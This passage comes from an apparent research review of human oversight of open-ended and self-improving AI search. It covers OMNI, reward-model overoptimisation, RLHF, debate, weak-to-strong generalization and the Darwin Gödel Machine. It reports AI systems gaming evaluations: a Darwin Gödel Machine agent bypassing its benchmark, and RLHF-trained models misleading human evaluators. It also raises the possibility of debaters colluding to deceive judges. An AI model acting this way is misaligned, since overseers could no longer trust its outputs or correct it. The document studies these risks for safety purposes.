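In a third test, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, but not the bread, and it could not pick up the apple. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine, and wrote conditions for checking whether the agent had succeeded. Agents learned 13 tasks with OMNI, 2 with progress alone and none with random choice. However, the other two methods drew on random tasks of up to ten stages, most of them too hard, while GPT-4 was instructed to suggest tasks the agent could learn. The result therefore doesn't show how much of OMNI's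 lead came from suggesting interesting tasks and how much from suggesting tasks of suitable difficulty.

### When a human idea of interest misleads

One OMNI experiment went wrong in a way that is relevant to human steering. Zhang and colleagues gave the Crafter agent some tasks under several names, such as "collect wood" and "gather wood". Once the agent had mastered "collect wood", GPT-3 labelled "gather wood" boring. Most people would have agreed, but the agent did not understand English, so it had to learn the task separately under each name.

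With this mistake, OMNI learned 307 tasks, about the same as the 302 the program learned using progress alone. With the researchers' labels, OMNI learned 389. It learned 393 after Zhang and colleagues added to the instructions that the agent had no prior knowledge of language and perceived synonyms as different tasks.

GPT-3 had imitated human judgement well enough, but that judgement relied on an assumption that was false for this agent. Correcting the mistake required someone who understood the system. People who didn't know how the agent read its instructions would probably have given the same answer as GPT-3, so more human comparisons of the same kind might have reinforced the mistake.

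Zhang and colleagues investigated because OMNI did no better on some measures than looking at progress alone, and they found the cause by comparing OMNI with the version that used their own labels. The correction was then easy, which suggests that people can improve such a search with little effort. The researchers acknowledge, however, that people could not always write such labels for a more complex domain. There, a similar mistake might look like slow progress. In preliminary trials, they also found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could revise their labels after being shown that success rates differed between synonyms. If this works reliably, the model could correct some of its own mistakes, at least those that affect a measurement it is given.

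### OMNI-EPIC: a model writes the tasks and judges them

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks and the fixed simulated world. A language model receives related tasks from the archive, including failures, and describes a new one. A model then writes a program that creates the world, the reward and a test for success, with up to five attempts to make the program run. Next, a model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is uninteresting. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on it. The archive records successes and failures, so both influence later tasks.

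In one run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the model rejected only one as uninteresting in the final check. However, the model that proposed the tasks also had instructions to make them interesting.

To measure the value of these judgements, Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one version without the archive and another without the request for interesting tasks. They report that the full system produced more varied tasks and that the difference was significant at the 5% level. But if each run counts as one observation, an exact two-sided test with only three runs per method cannot give a p-value below 10%, however large the difference.

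The full system also did better on a measure of progress that counts the interesting new tasks a search creates and solves. Each method ran five times here, which is enough for a significant result. But a language model determined which tasks counted as interesting, which gives an obvious advantage to a system that uses a language model to choose its tasks.

In the evaluation, fifty people judged whether the robot had completed its tasks, but not whether the tasks were interesting or safe. They agreed with the automatic success test 72.7% of the time. The disagreements matter because that test decides whether a task enters the archive as a success, and later tasks build on those successes.

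A task called "Construction Site Cleanup" shows why such tests can be wrong. According to its description, the robot has to pick up 15 bricks, metal scraps and planks, one at a time, put each in the correct bin and avoid two moving vehicles. The program the model wrote is much less strict. It counts an object as picked up when the robot touches it, doesn't enforce the limit of one at a time, and counts an object as delivered once it touches the right bin, even if it then rolls away. The excavator is supposed to swing its arm through half a circle, but the program represents it as a ball that travels in a full circle.

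No robot trained on this task, because it comes from a longer run in which the researchers assumed every task was solvable. But a robot trained on it could score well by pushing rubbish against the bins. A person who approved the description would have approved a different task from the one in the program. To catch the difference, a reviewer would have to read about a hundred lines of code for a single task, and this run had 200 rounds.

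### AI ratings and human ratings

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), Bradley, Dai and colleagues tested more directly whether an AI judge agrees with people. Their search produced short texts, including opinions about eating vegetables and stories about a spy and a politician. One language model wrote variations of the texts in an archive, and another rated each variation's quality and placed it on a scale, such as romance to horror. The archive kept the best text for each part of the scale.

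The search clearly beat every alternative on the AI judge's scores over five runs of 2,000 rounds each. Bradley and colleagues and some of their coworkers then rated a selection of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows averages over three sets of topics.

| Method | Human score for quality and diversity | Human quality rating | AI and human agree | Two humans agree |
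|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt every time, no search | 0.767 | 4.133 | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Search for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.533 | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| Search for quality and diversity | 0.772 | 3.900 | 83.3% | 80.0% |

The agreement columns show how often raters agreed on the type of text, for example whether a story is closer to romance or horror. Across all five methods in the study, the AI agreed with a person 74% of the time and two people agreed with each other 73% of the time, so on this question the AI was about as good a substitute for a person as another person was.

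The AI judge scored the search well above repeating the same prompt for quality and diversity, but the human raters saw almost no difference, and they rated the individual texts from the repeated prompt slightly higher. The human study was small, so it may have missed a real improvement. Still, anyone who relied on the AI's scores alone would have overestimated what the search achieved.

Over-optimisation may explain part of the gap. AI and human quality ratings mostly rose together, but the relationship weakened among texts that the AI rated between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrases that raised the AI's rating without improving the text. Because the search keeps the highest-scoring text in each cell, the AI's ratings of those texts can still be wrong even if it agrees well with humans on average. Bradley and colleagues suggest training the AI to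 recognise manipulative texts, or using several different models in the hope that they make different mistakes.

The scale also affected the stories. When Bradley and colleagues asked for a range from heroic spies to heroic politicians, many stories focused on the hero and neglected what happened between the two characters. The instructions didn't include this interaction, though a writer would have cared about it.

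In a separate experiment, GPT-4 both wrote and rated poems. The search scored 130 for quality and diversity, compared with 99 for repeatedly rewriting the same poem and 76 for writing unrelated ones. GPT-4's ratings of the same poem never varied by more than a point, but this consistency does not rule out systematic error.

### Safety as an untested outcome

These experiments support the claim that human judgement makes open-ended search more efficient and its results more relevant. Woolley and Stanley's users found solutions sooner, OMNI's agent learned more of the tasks its designers cared about, and online workers preferred the more varied images. The experiments provide much less evidence about alignment. The main comparisons measured speed, variety, quality, interest and success at tasks, but not the number of harmful artifacts. An agent that learned 14 of 15 useful skills would have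 received the same score if it had also learned dangerous ones.

Rainbow Teaming, one of the tools in Clune's case for self-improving AI, concerns safety. It uses evolutionary search to generate varied prompts intended to make a language model produce undesirable answers (Samvelyan, 2024, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*). Developers used it to test and improve Meta's Llama 3 models. Because it searches for harmful results, it doesn't test whether human steering could keep a search away from them.

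The artifacts were also easy to judge. People can tell whether two pictures look alike, whether a story is a romance and whether a robot has reached the end of a bridge. The construction task comes closest to the evaluation limit, because its flaws are hidden in code, but nobody asked the participants to look for them. Ding and colleagues' refreshed model learned from simulated or predicted answers, which were as easy to obtain at the end of the run as at the start. Real judges might have needed more time or made more mistakes as the artifacts became stranger.

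Researchers could test safety with much of the same experimental setup. OMNI's simulated kitchen already records whether each object is broken and whether each stove burner is on. Breaking every plate and leaving the stove on are both new, learnable skills. An experimenter could run the search with no reviewers, with a language model reviewer and with human reviewers, and count how often the agent trains on tasks that damage the kitchen. To study what happens near the evaluation limit, the experimenter could hide part of the kitchen from the reviewers and compare their verdicts with the simulator's records.

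## Experiments: judging outputs that exceed the evaluator

Researchers who study preference-based training already run tests much like the one proposed for OMNI's kitchen. They ask a judge to supervise an AI system on a task for which the judge lacks enough time, knowledge or ability, then compare the judge's verdicts with the right answers. In these experiments, training a system to win approval could make its outputs more convincing without making them more accurate. Judges did considerably better with help from AI but still made more mistakes than experts. The researchers always knew the right answers or defined them in advance, which nobody could do for an unprecedented artifact.

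### A preference model under pressure

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of thousands of outputs, and paying people to judge them all would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large preference model instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They took pairs of answers that a language model had written to everyday instructions and labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They used these labels to train smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the language model against each of the smaller models and recorded how the gold score changed.

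The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to the same instruction, and the program keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. Choosing from more answers takes the output further from what the language model would normally write. The divergence from the starting model is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

and its square root, d, serves as the distance travelled. Gao and colleagues found that true quality, measured from where the language model started, follows the curve

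R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how much the preference model's errors reduce it as the distance grows. The formula was chosen using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain in quality peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per instruction and falling back to zero takes about 200 billion, so a single round of selection would hardly ever lose the whole gain.

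Repeated selection reaches that point much sooner. Suppose the program picks the best of 512 candidates, the most that POET generated in a round, and developers retrain the generator until it produces outputs exactly like the winners. The best of 512 in the second round is then as strongly selected as the best of 512 × 512 from the original generator. Ferbach and colleagues studied a similar loop.

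| Rounds of picking the best of 512 | Equivalent to the best of | Distance d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 2.3 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 262,000 | 3.4 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 134 million | 4.2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 69 billion | 4.9 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 35 trillion | 5.5 | −0.54 |

The outputs get worse from the second round, and after the fifth they are worse than those of the original generator. The preference model's score still rises in every round, so anyone who watched only that score would miss the decline. This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the preference model between rounds, and from the second round on it extrapolates beyond the 60,000 answers that Gao and colleagues tested.

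Larger preference models made β smaller. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size did little better than guessing. Using a language model five times as large made almost no difference to where quality peaked.

Gao and colleagues also optimised the language model by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and added the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance from that model but did not improve quality at any given distance, so it worked like stopping the training early. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

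### Does the curve apply to a search for novelty?

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality to the limits of the preference model's training data. For example, if longer answers in the data tend to be better, the preference model learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, at lengths where longer answers are no longer better. A search that rewards novelty is designed to move away from familiar outputs, so it may reach the part of the curve where quality falls.

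That conclusion is an inference, because nobody in these experiments rewarded novelty. Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning, for instance, needed far more of it than best-of-n sampling for the same change in quality, and followed a different curve:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

There is no reason to assume that a third method would follow either curve with the same α and β.

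A search can also diverge widely without exploiting the preference model. If it randomly varies a picture's background, and the background affects neither the score nor the true quality, the divergence grows but quality doesn't fall. Novelty becomes a problem when the search also selects for a high score, because it then favors the unfamiliar artifacts that the preference model overrates. The closest direct evidence comes from the text search by Bradley and colleagues, in which AI ratings no longer matched human ratings among texts with almost perfect AI scores. Researchers could settle the question by repeating the experiment with novelty bonuses of different sizes and a hidden gold model to record true quality.

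In other ways the experiment probably understates the danger. The gold model's preferences were correct by definition, so they couldn't include the kinds of mistakes people make. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the preference model deliberately. Gao and colleagues say their curves may no longer apply to systems that can.

Asking people again remains the natural remedy, and the curve for reinforcement learning allows an estimate of its value. If developers divide the training into k equal stages and collect fresh comparisons for each, true quality at the end is higher by

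β · d · ln k

Going from one stage to ten adds 2.3βd, and going from ten to a hundred adds only the same amount again but takes ten times as many rounds of human work. Gao and colleagues calculated this without testing it, and assumed that α and β stay the same from stage to stage. That would require people to judge the last stage as accurately as the first, which is doubtful for a search approaching the evaluation limit.

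### How far more comparisons go

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same kind of curve in methods that train a language model on human comparisons without first fitting a separate preference model. The formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods well when GPT-4's verdicts are used as a proxy for true quality. Over-optimisation therefore occurs even without a separate preference model. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove it either, and may have made it worse.

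Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how quality depends on the number of comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and preference models of up to 4 billion. They trained the preference models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true quality each could reach through best-of-n sampling. The peak gain grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

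They also prove a limit for a simplified case in which true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the score of one output reveals nothing about another. No way of using M comparisons can then gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted divergence and p is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given request. If every output is relevant, so that p = 1, and K is large, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ. A million comparisons raise that limit to 5.4σ, an increase of 38% for a thousand times the work. Doubling the original limit would take about 8 trillion.

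Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because faster growth risks over-optimisation. Each additional unit of divergence therefore needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons. This would severely restrict a search that is supposed to keep moving away from its starting point, since steady progress would require exponentially more human work.

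Gains also grew slowly in the experiments, which used real preference models. This matters because the proof may be too pessimistic about such models, which can learn from one output how to judge a similar one. For the smallest model, √(ln M) accounts for 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and ln M for 99.0%, so the two are almost impossible to tell apart. A straight line in M accounts for only 57%. The results are therefore strong evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The pattern also held when a third of the comparisons differed from the gold model's true preference, though these errors were random.

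Aouad and colleagues fixed the set of comparisons before optimising. For future work, they propose testing on human preferences and studying whether a search would do better if people judged its newest artifacts as it ran.

### When people approve wrong answers

Human judges add their own errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how often people approved language models' wrong outputs before and after the models were trained on stand-ins for human approval. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several readers without a time limit had established the correct answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, and an average of 34 tests per problem showed whether it worked.

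Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the questions, each with a different preference model. One preference model was based on human verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two AI answers is better. The researchers had too few human verdicts on the programs to fit a preference model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because they had seen that people usually check a program with a few simple tests of their own. The reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another.

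The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| | Questions, trained on verdicts about arguments | Questions, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | Programs |
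|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Human verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more accurate after training. The last row counts only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training, so an easier or harder mix of questions can't explain the change. The evaluators hadn't become careless either. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

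In the first column, people choosing between two options were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. A majority vote of three people would have been wrong 63% of the time if their errors were independent and all answers were equally hard.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of approval. These models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the reward caused the problem, since the same kind of training worked well with a better reward. Developers of an open-ended search who have a trusted test for an artifact should therefore let the search optimise for passing it, and use human approval only for what the test leaves out.

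The experiment used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and created the evaluation limit artificially by restricting time. People could judge these questions when they had enough time, as the readers who set the correct answers did. But time is also short in a large search. Reviewing 512 candidates takes about 26 hours per round at three minutes each, and about 85 hours at ten minutes each.

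Checking an answer to a question was only slightly easier than producing one, because an evaluator who wanted to be sure had to read much of the same passage. Checking a program was easy for anyone who had the 34 tests, but the evaluators didn't have them and had to invent their own, as would the first people to see an unfamiliar artifact.

### A person with an AI assistant

The main reply to these results is assisted evaluation. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simple form of it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, letting people chat with an AI model before deciding. They used sandwiching, a design by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less so than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then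 assess how well they did. Bowman and colleagues used published answers instead of experts.

The assistant had 52 billion parameters and often made mistakes. One group of participants used it to answer exam questions from school to professional level. Another group used it for questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with only five minutes to answer. Every question had four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

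| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant scored about ten points higher than the assistant at its best, and much higher than people working alone. A judge can therefore get more accurate answers from an unreliable system than the system gives by itself. This is the most encouraging result for human steering in these experiments, because reviewers of an open-ended search would be in the same position as these judges.

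The participants' notes suggest how they did it. On the stories, they asked the assistant for a quotation and then looked it up. This took much less time than reading the whole text, so checking an answer was easier than producing one. On the exam questions, they often had no text to consult, so they asked about each option separately, restarted the conversation and looked for contradictions. This exposes an assistant that is guessing, but not one that gives the same wrong answer every time.

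Voting also helped less on the exam questions when participants had the assistant. Without it, a vote among four people was 8.8 points more accurate than one person, but with it the vote added only 2.6 points. This may be because the participants had started to share the assistant's errors, which a vote can't remove.

The group's combined answer was wrong on 19% of the 84 exam questions where it reached the highest level of confidence, and on 12% of the 89 such questions about the stories. Bowman and colleagues consider the method too unreliable for high-stakes decisions. They report that participants sometimes accepted false claims because the assistant made them sound plausible.

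The study was small, with four participants per task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each group who did so well without help that the assistant had little to add. Unlike reviewers of unprecedented artifacts, the participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Their accuracy barely improved over time, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback removed one of the main difficulties, knowing when a method has become reliable enough to use.

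The assistant also received no further training on these participants' verdicts. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people became worse at judging a model's outputs after the model had that kind of training. An assistant that helps reviewers at first might therefore help them less once developers have optimised it for the reviewers' approval.

### Debate and the gap in ability

Debate is meant to keep working under such training. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. If one makes a false claim, the other has an incentive to expose it, so the judge may only have to follow a criticism that would have been hard for the judge to find alone.

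*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares debate with two alternatives. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer, which may be wrong. In the other, the judge answers without help, which shows whether debate adds anything. The judges were language models weaker than the debaters. The debaters were not trained on the judges' verdicts, although the theory predicts accurate supervision only after such training is complete. The experiment therefore measures how well debate informs a judge, but not what debaters would learn if they were trained to win.

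In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the success of debate changes as the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge grows. They tested 13 language models, and did so more systematically than earlier researchers, who had tested only a few. They took 20 questions from each of four collections, including one about common misconceptions and one about long stories. The debaters argued for three rounds, and the judge had to decide without seeing any source text.

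Engels and colleagues compared the models using ratings like those in chess, where a player 400 points behind can expect to win about one game in 11. Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a rating as a judge and a rating as a debater.

On three of the four collections, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at defeating a judge. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions, general ability made little difference to performance in either role. Engels and colleagues expected debaters' performance to change little with general ability because debate is adversarial. When the same model argues for both sides, for example, any gain in skill helps the true answer as well as the false one.

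This is promising because it suggests that stronger debaters don't automatically overwhelm a judge. But it also means most of the improvement has to come from the judge. Developers can replace an AI judge with a better one, but human judges improve slowly, if at all.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how well debate would work across a large gap in ability. In their calculation, a trusted model may judge a slightly stronger one, which then judges the next, and so on, and every step has to succeed. With the best number of steps, they estimate a 51.7% chance of success at a gap of 400 points. A judge who picked a side at random in a single debate would be right 50% of the time, so debate has almost no value as a safeguard at that gap.

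The estimate is uncertain. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so Engels and colleagues had to extend their fitted lines to reach the figure for a 400-point gap. They also told the debaters which side to take and assumed that the two would really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

All the questions had known answers, and the judge was at a disadvantage partly because they lacked information. Someone who hasn't seen a story can still understand a quotation from it, whereas a reviewer who can't follow a new kind of proof or program can't use the evidence even when all of it is available. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) requires debate to be reliable in that situation too, and a test that withholds texts can't show whether it is.

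### Learning more than the supervisor knows

A strong model might also do the right thing despite poor supervision, because it already understands the task and only needs a rough indication of what people want. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI, using small models in place of human supervisors. The team included Adrien Ecoffet, who had written about steering open-ended search three years earlier. They proceeded in three steps:

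1. Train a small model on correct answers and let it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
2. Train a much larger model on those labels.
3. Train the same large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

(large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct answers − small model)

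If the small model scores 60% and the large model, which could reach 90%, scores 75% with weak labels, the large model has recovered half the gap.

The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The tasks were answering 22 sets of language questions, solving a set of chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. Adding a term to the training objective that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

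These results are relevant to shared human errors in a way that results from randomly reversed labels are not, because the small model's mistakes came from a lack of ability and so followed a pattern. The large model still overcame many of them.

The method worked much less well for predicting human preferences. Preference models perform this task, so it matters most for human steering. The result gives little reason to expect that a powerful preference model would recognize its human teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference-based training will probably scale poorly to superhuman systems without further work.

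They also give two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their experiment. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human behaviour, so imitating human errors may be easy for them, whereas GPT-4 may have had no comparable knowledge of how a small model makes mistakes. GPT-4 had also learned from a great deal of text in which people solve such tasks correctly, and no such text exists for problems that no human has solved.

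*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) provides some theory for these findings. The main limits come from the supervisor's quality and the training objective. The supervisor must be reasonably accurate and appropriately confident in its labels. If training goes on too long, the strong model starts to fit the supervisor's mistakes. This is much like over-optimisation, and stopping early helps with both.

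The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree on tasks that involve predicting a quantity. Developers could measure that disagreement without knowing the right answer. They would still have to decide whether the assumptions hold, because a strong model can also disagree with its supervisor and be wrong.

Burns and colleagues needed correct answers to train the small models and to calculate how much of the performance gap the large models had recovered. They also consulted correct answers many times while improving their methods, although they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later. Developers without correct answers could still train a strong model on human labels, but they couldn't tell whether it had recovered 20% or 80% of the gap.

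### Checking that an artifact works and checking that it is harmless

Reviewers can often confirm that an artifact works without understanding it, as with the unrecognisable training images Clune's networks generated. A computer can likewise check every step of a formal proof.

Checking that an artifact is harmless can be much harder than checking that it works. One successful run proves that a program can do its job, but to show that it is harmless, someone has to consider everything it might do. A program that deletes files on a certain date passes every test that developers run before that date. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues had a simpler task, since they only had to decide whether a program gave the right output, and they still approved almost half of the faulty programs written by the trained model.

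Assisted evaluation could also help reviewers detect harm. For example, an assistant could point to a suspicious line of code, and the reviewer could examine it, much as Bowman's participants asked for a quotation and looked it up. But if the assistant found nothing suspicious, the reviewer would have to trust it or search the whole program.

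## Observation: human overseers where AI systems develop AI

People already oversee AI systems that help build other AI systems, without known correct answers to check the work against. In the research programs closest to AI-generating algorithms, people design the search and watch it run, but benchmark scores determine which artifacts it keeps. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people choose the research questions and often step in while AI agents work on them. By the companies' own figures, the agents' output is growing much faster than the time people have to check it.

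### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system that tests each change and keeps an archive of the results. Clune co-wrote the paper with Jenny Zhang, who had earlier led the work on OMNI.

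The search begins with a single coding agent, a program that gives a language model a software problem and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The language model itself never changes. Each round produces a new version of the program around it:

1. The search picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
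2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature that it lacks.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which makes a new agent.
4. The search tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well. The agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Both the self-modification and the archive contributed. Progress soon tapered off when the original agent made all the changes, and one bad change made later progress harder when the search kept only the latest agent.

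The improvements also carried over to another benchmark and another language model. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. With a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent. But these language models are several generations old, and Zhang and colleagues note that newer ones can manage such benchmarks with simpler programs around them. The same search might therefore produce smaller gains today.

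The researchers chose the benchmarks and confined the agents to sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. They limited how long each agent could run and monitored scores and code changes. The archive records which agent each new one came from, so they could trace a change to its origin and return to an earlier version. People set the incentives beforehand and could audit or stop the search, but they took no part in evaluating or selecting proposed changes.

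Auditing was manageable because the search produced only about six agents a day, and the changes that led to the best ones were ordinary engineering. For example, one change let an agent replace a single piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file. Another had an agent make several attempts at a problem and use a language model to choose the best.

Selecting agents by hand might have worked less well than auditing. Twice during the SWE-bench run, in rounds 4 and 56, a new agent scored lower than its parent but later had descendants that beat every earlier agent. A reviewer who approved only improvements would have rejected both agents and lost their descendants.

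In a separate experiment, one agent reached a perfect score by getting around the evaluation without solving the underlying problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, a search that selects for benchmark scores could make agents less safe with each generation. Among other options, they suggest exploring a component that agents can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

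The team that built the most prominent working example also asks how people should stay involved as such systems become more powerful. It considers making oversight an objective to optimise, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training language models to judge on people's behalf. Either way, the search would optimise against a learned substitute for human judgement. The team thus describes the safeguard largely as preference-based training, and it acknowledges that both options raise problems of scale and reliability.

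### Successors that change more of themselves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent looks for improvements by following a fixed procedure that people wrote. *Hyperagents*, which Zhang and Clune also worked on, lets the agents edit that procedure. On Polyglot, this raised the score from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's. More importantly, the agents' skill at making improvements carried over to another subject. The researchers took the procedures that agents had developed while working on paper reviews and robots, and used them to produce agents that grade mathematics. After 50 rounds, the median score on the grading test had risen from 0% to 63%, compared with a median of 0% using the original procedure.

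The first agents were less weak than a score of zero implies, because they failed by giving their answers in the wrong format. Part of the gain came from learning to use the right format.

In two of the tasks in *Hyperagents*, the agent imitates human judgement. In one, it reads a research paper and predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted it. The best agents were right 71% of the time in the median of five runs, compared with 63% for a human-designed reviewer program. In the other, the agent grades solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Starting from a human-designed grader, the search raised agreement with expert grades from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full test.

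Agents like these could eventually decide what an open-ended search keeps. The search would then rely on models of human judgement that a search had optimised. The paper-review agent learned to reproduce the conferences' decisions, including any mistakes in them, and it disagrees with those decisions on nearly three papers in ten. The researchers say the task doesn't test whether an agent writes good reviews.

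The agents also took over some of the work of a human supervisor. Without being told to, they added a tracker for their scores and a memory for notes about what had worked. In one run, version 66 accepted 94% of papers and was right about only 52%. In its notes, the agent attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous version, and the next version had stricter criteria for rejection. People can read such notes, and the researchers published all their logs. The notes save reviewers a lot of time if they are accurate, but reviewers who rely on them have to trust the agent's account of itself.

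In the main experiments in *Hyperagents*, agents could not change how the search selected parents or evaluated offspring. The paper gives safety as one reason for keeping these parts fixed, but it also reports preliminary tests in which agents improved parent selection, and it calls further steps in this direction promising. The Red Queen Gödel Machine already replaces its evaluators during a run. Each such step lets the system change a part of the search that people could previously understand once and not have to recheck. *Hyperagents* warns that self-modifying systems could change far faster than people can audit them, and that sandboxes and controlled evaluations may become inadequate.

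Other successors are hard to review for different reasons. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform. Someone who examined only that agent would learn little about why the search favours it. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. A person can review the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents between rounds, but Live-SWE-Agent may use a new tool before anyone has reviewed it.

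### How open-ended are they?

None of these systems is an AI-generating algorithm in Clune's full sense. They don't change the underlying language model, so they don't learn new architectures, and they work on tasks that people chose. They come closest to his second pillar, learned learning algorithms, because the agents can get better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues point out that a truly open-ended process would develop its tasks along with its agents, as POET did. The Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* use open-ended search, with an archive of agents and the freedom to build on lower-scoring ones, to raise scores on fixed benchmarks.

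Self-improvement doesn't require open-ended exploration. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a coding agent called SICA that edits its entire code, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish SICA from their own system because it lacks such exploration. Luo and colleagues set a stricter standard for calling improvement recursive. What a system retains from earlier improvements has to make its next revision better, and the part that makes the revisions has to help produce its own next improvement. A fixed procedure that keeps producing better agents doesn't meet this standard. The transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* is evidence for the first condition, but the paper says it has not yet shown unbounded or self-accelerating progress.

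Some of this research defines self-improvement as a process without continuous human supervision. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) describe a process that people start, after which a model repeatedly improves its own abilities. Two of their reasons for limiting the human role are that expert feedback is expensive and that it may stop being informative once a model is as capable as its supervisors. The second reason is the evaluation limit, which here is a problem for developers. Yang and colleagues respond to it with automated evaluation, which raises the question of who checks the evaluator.

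### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about themselves

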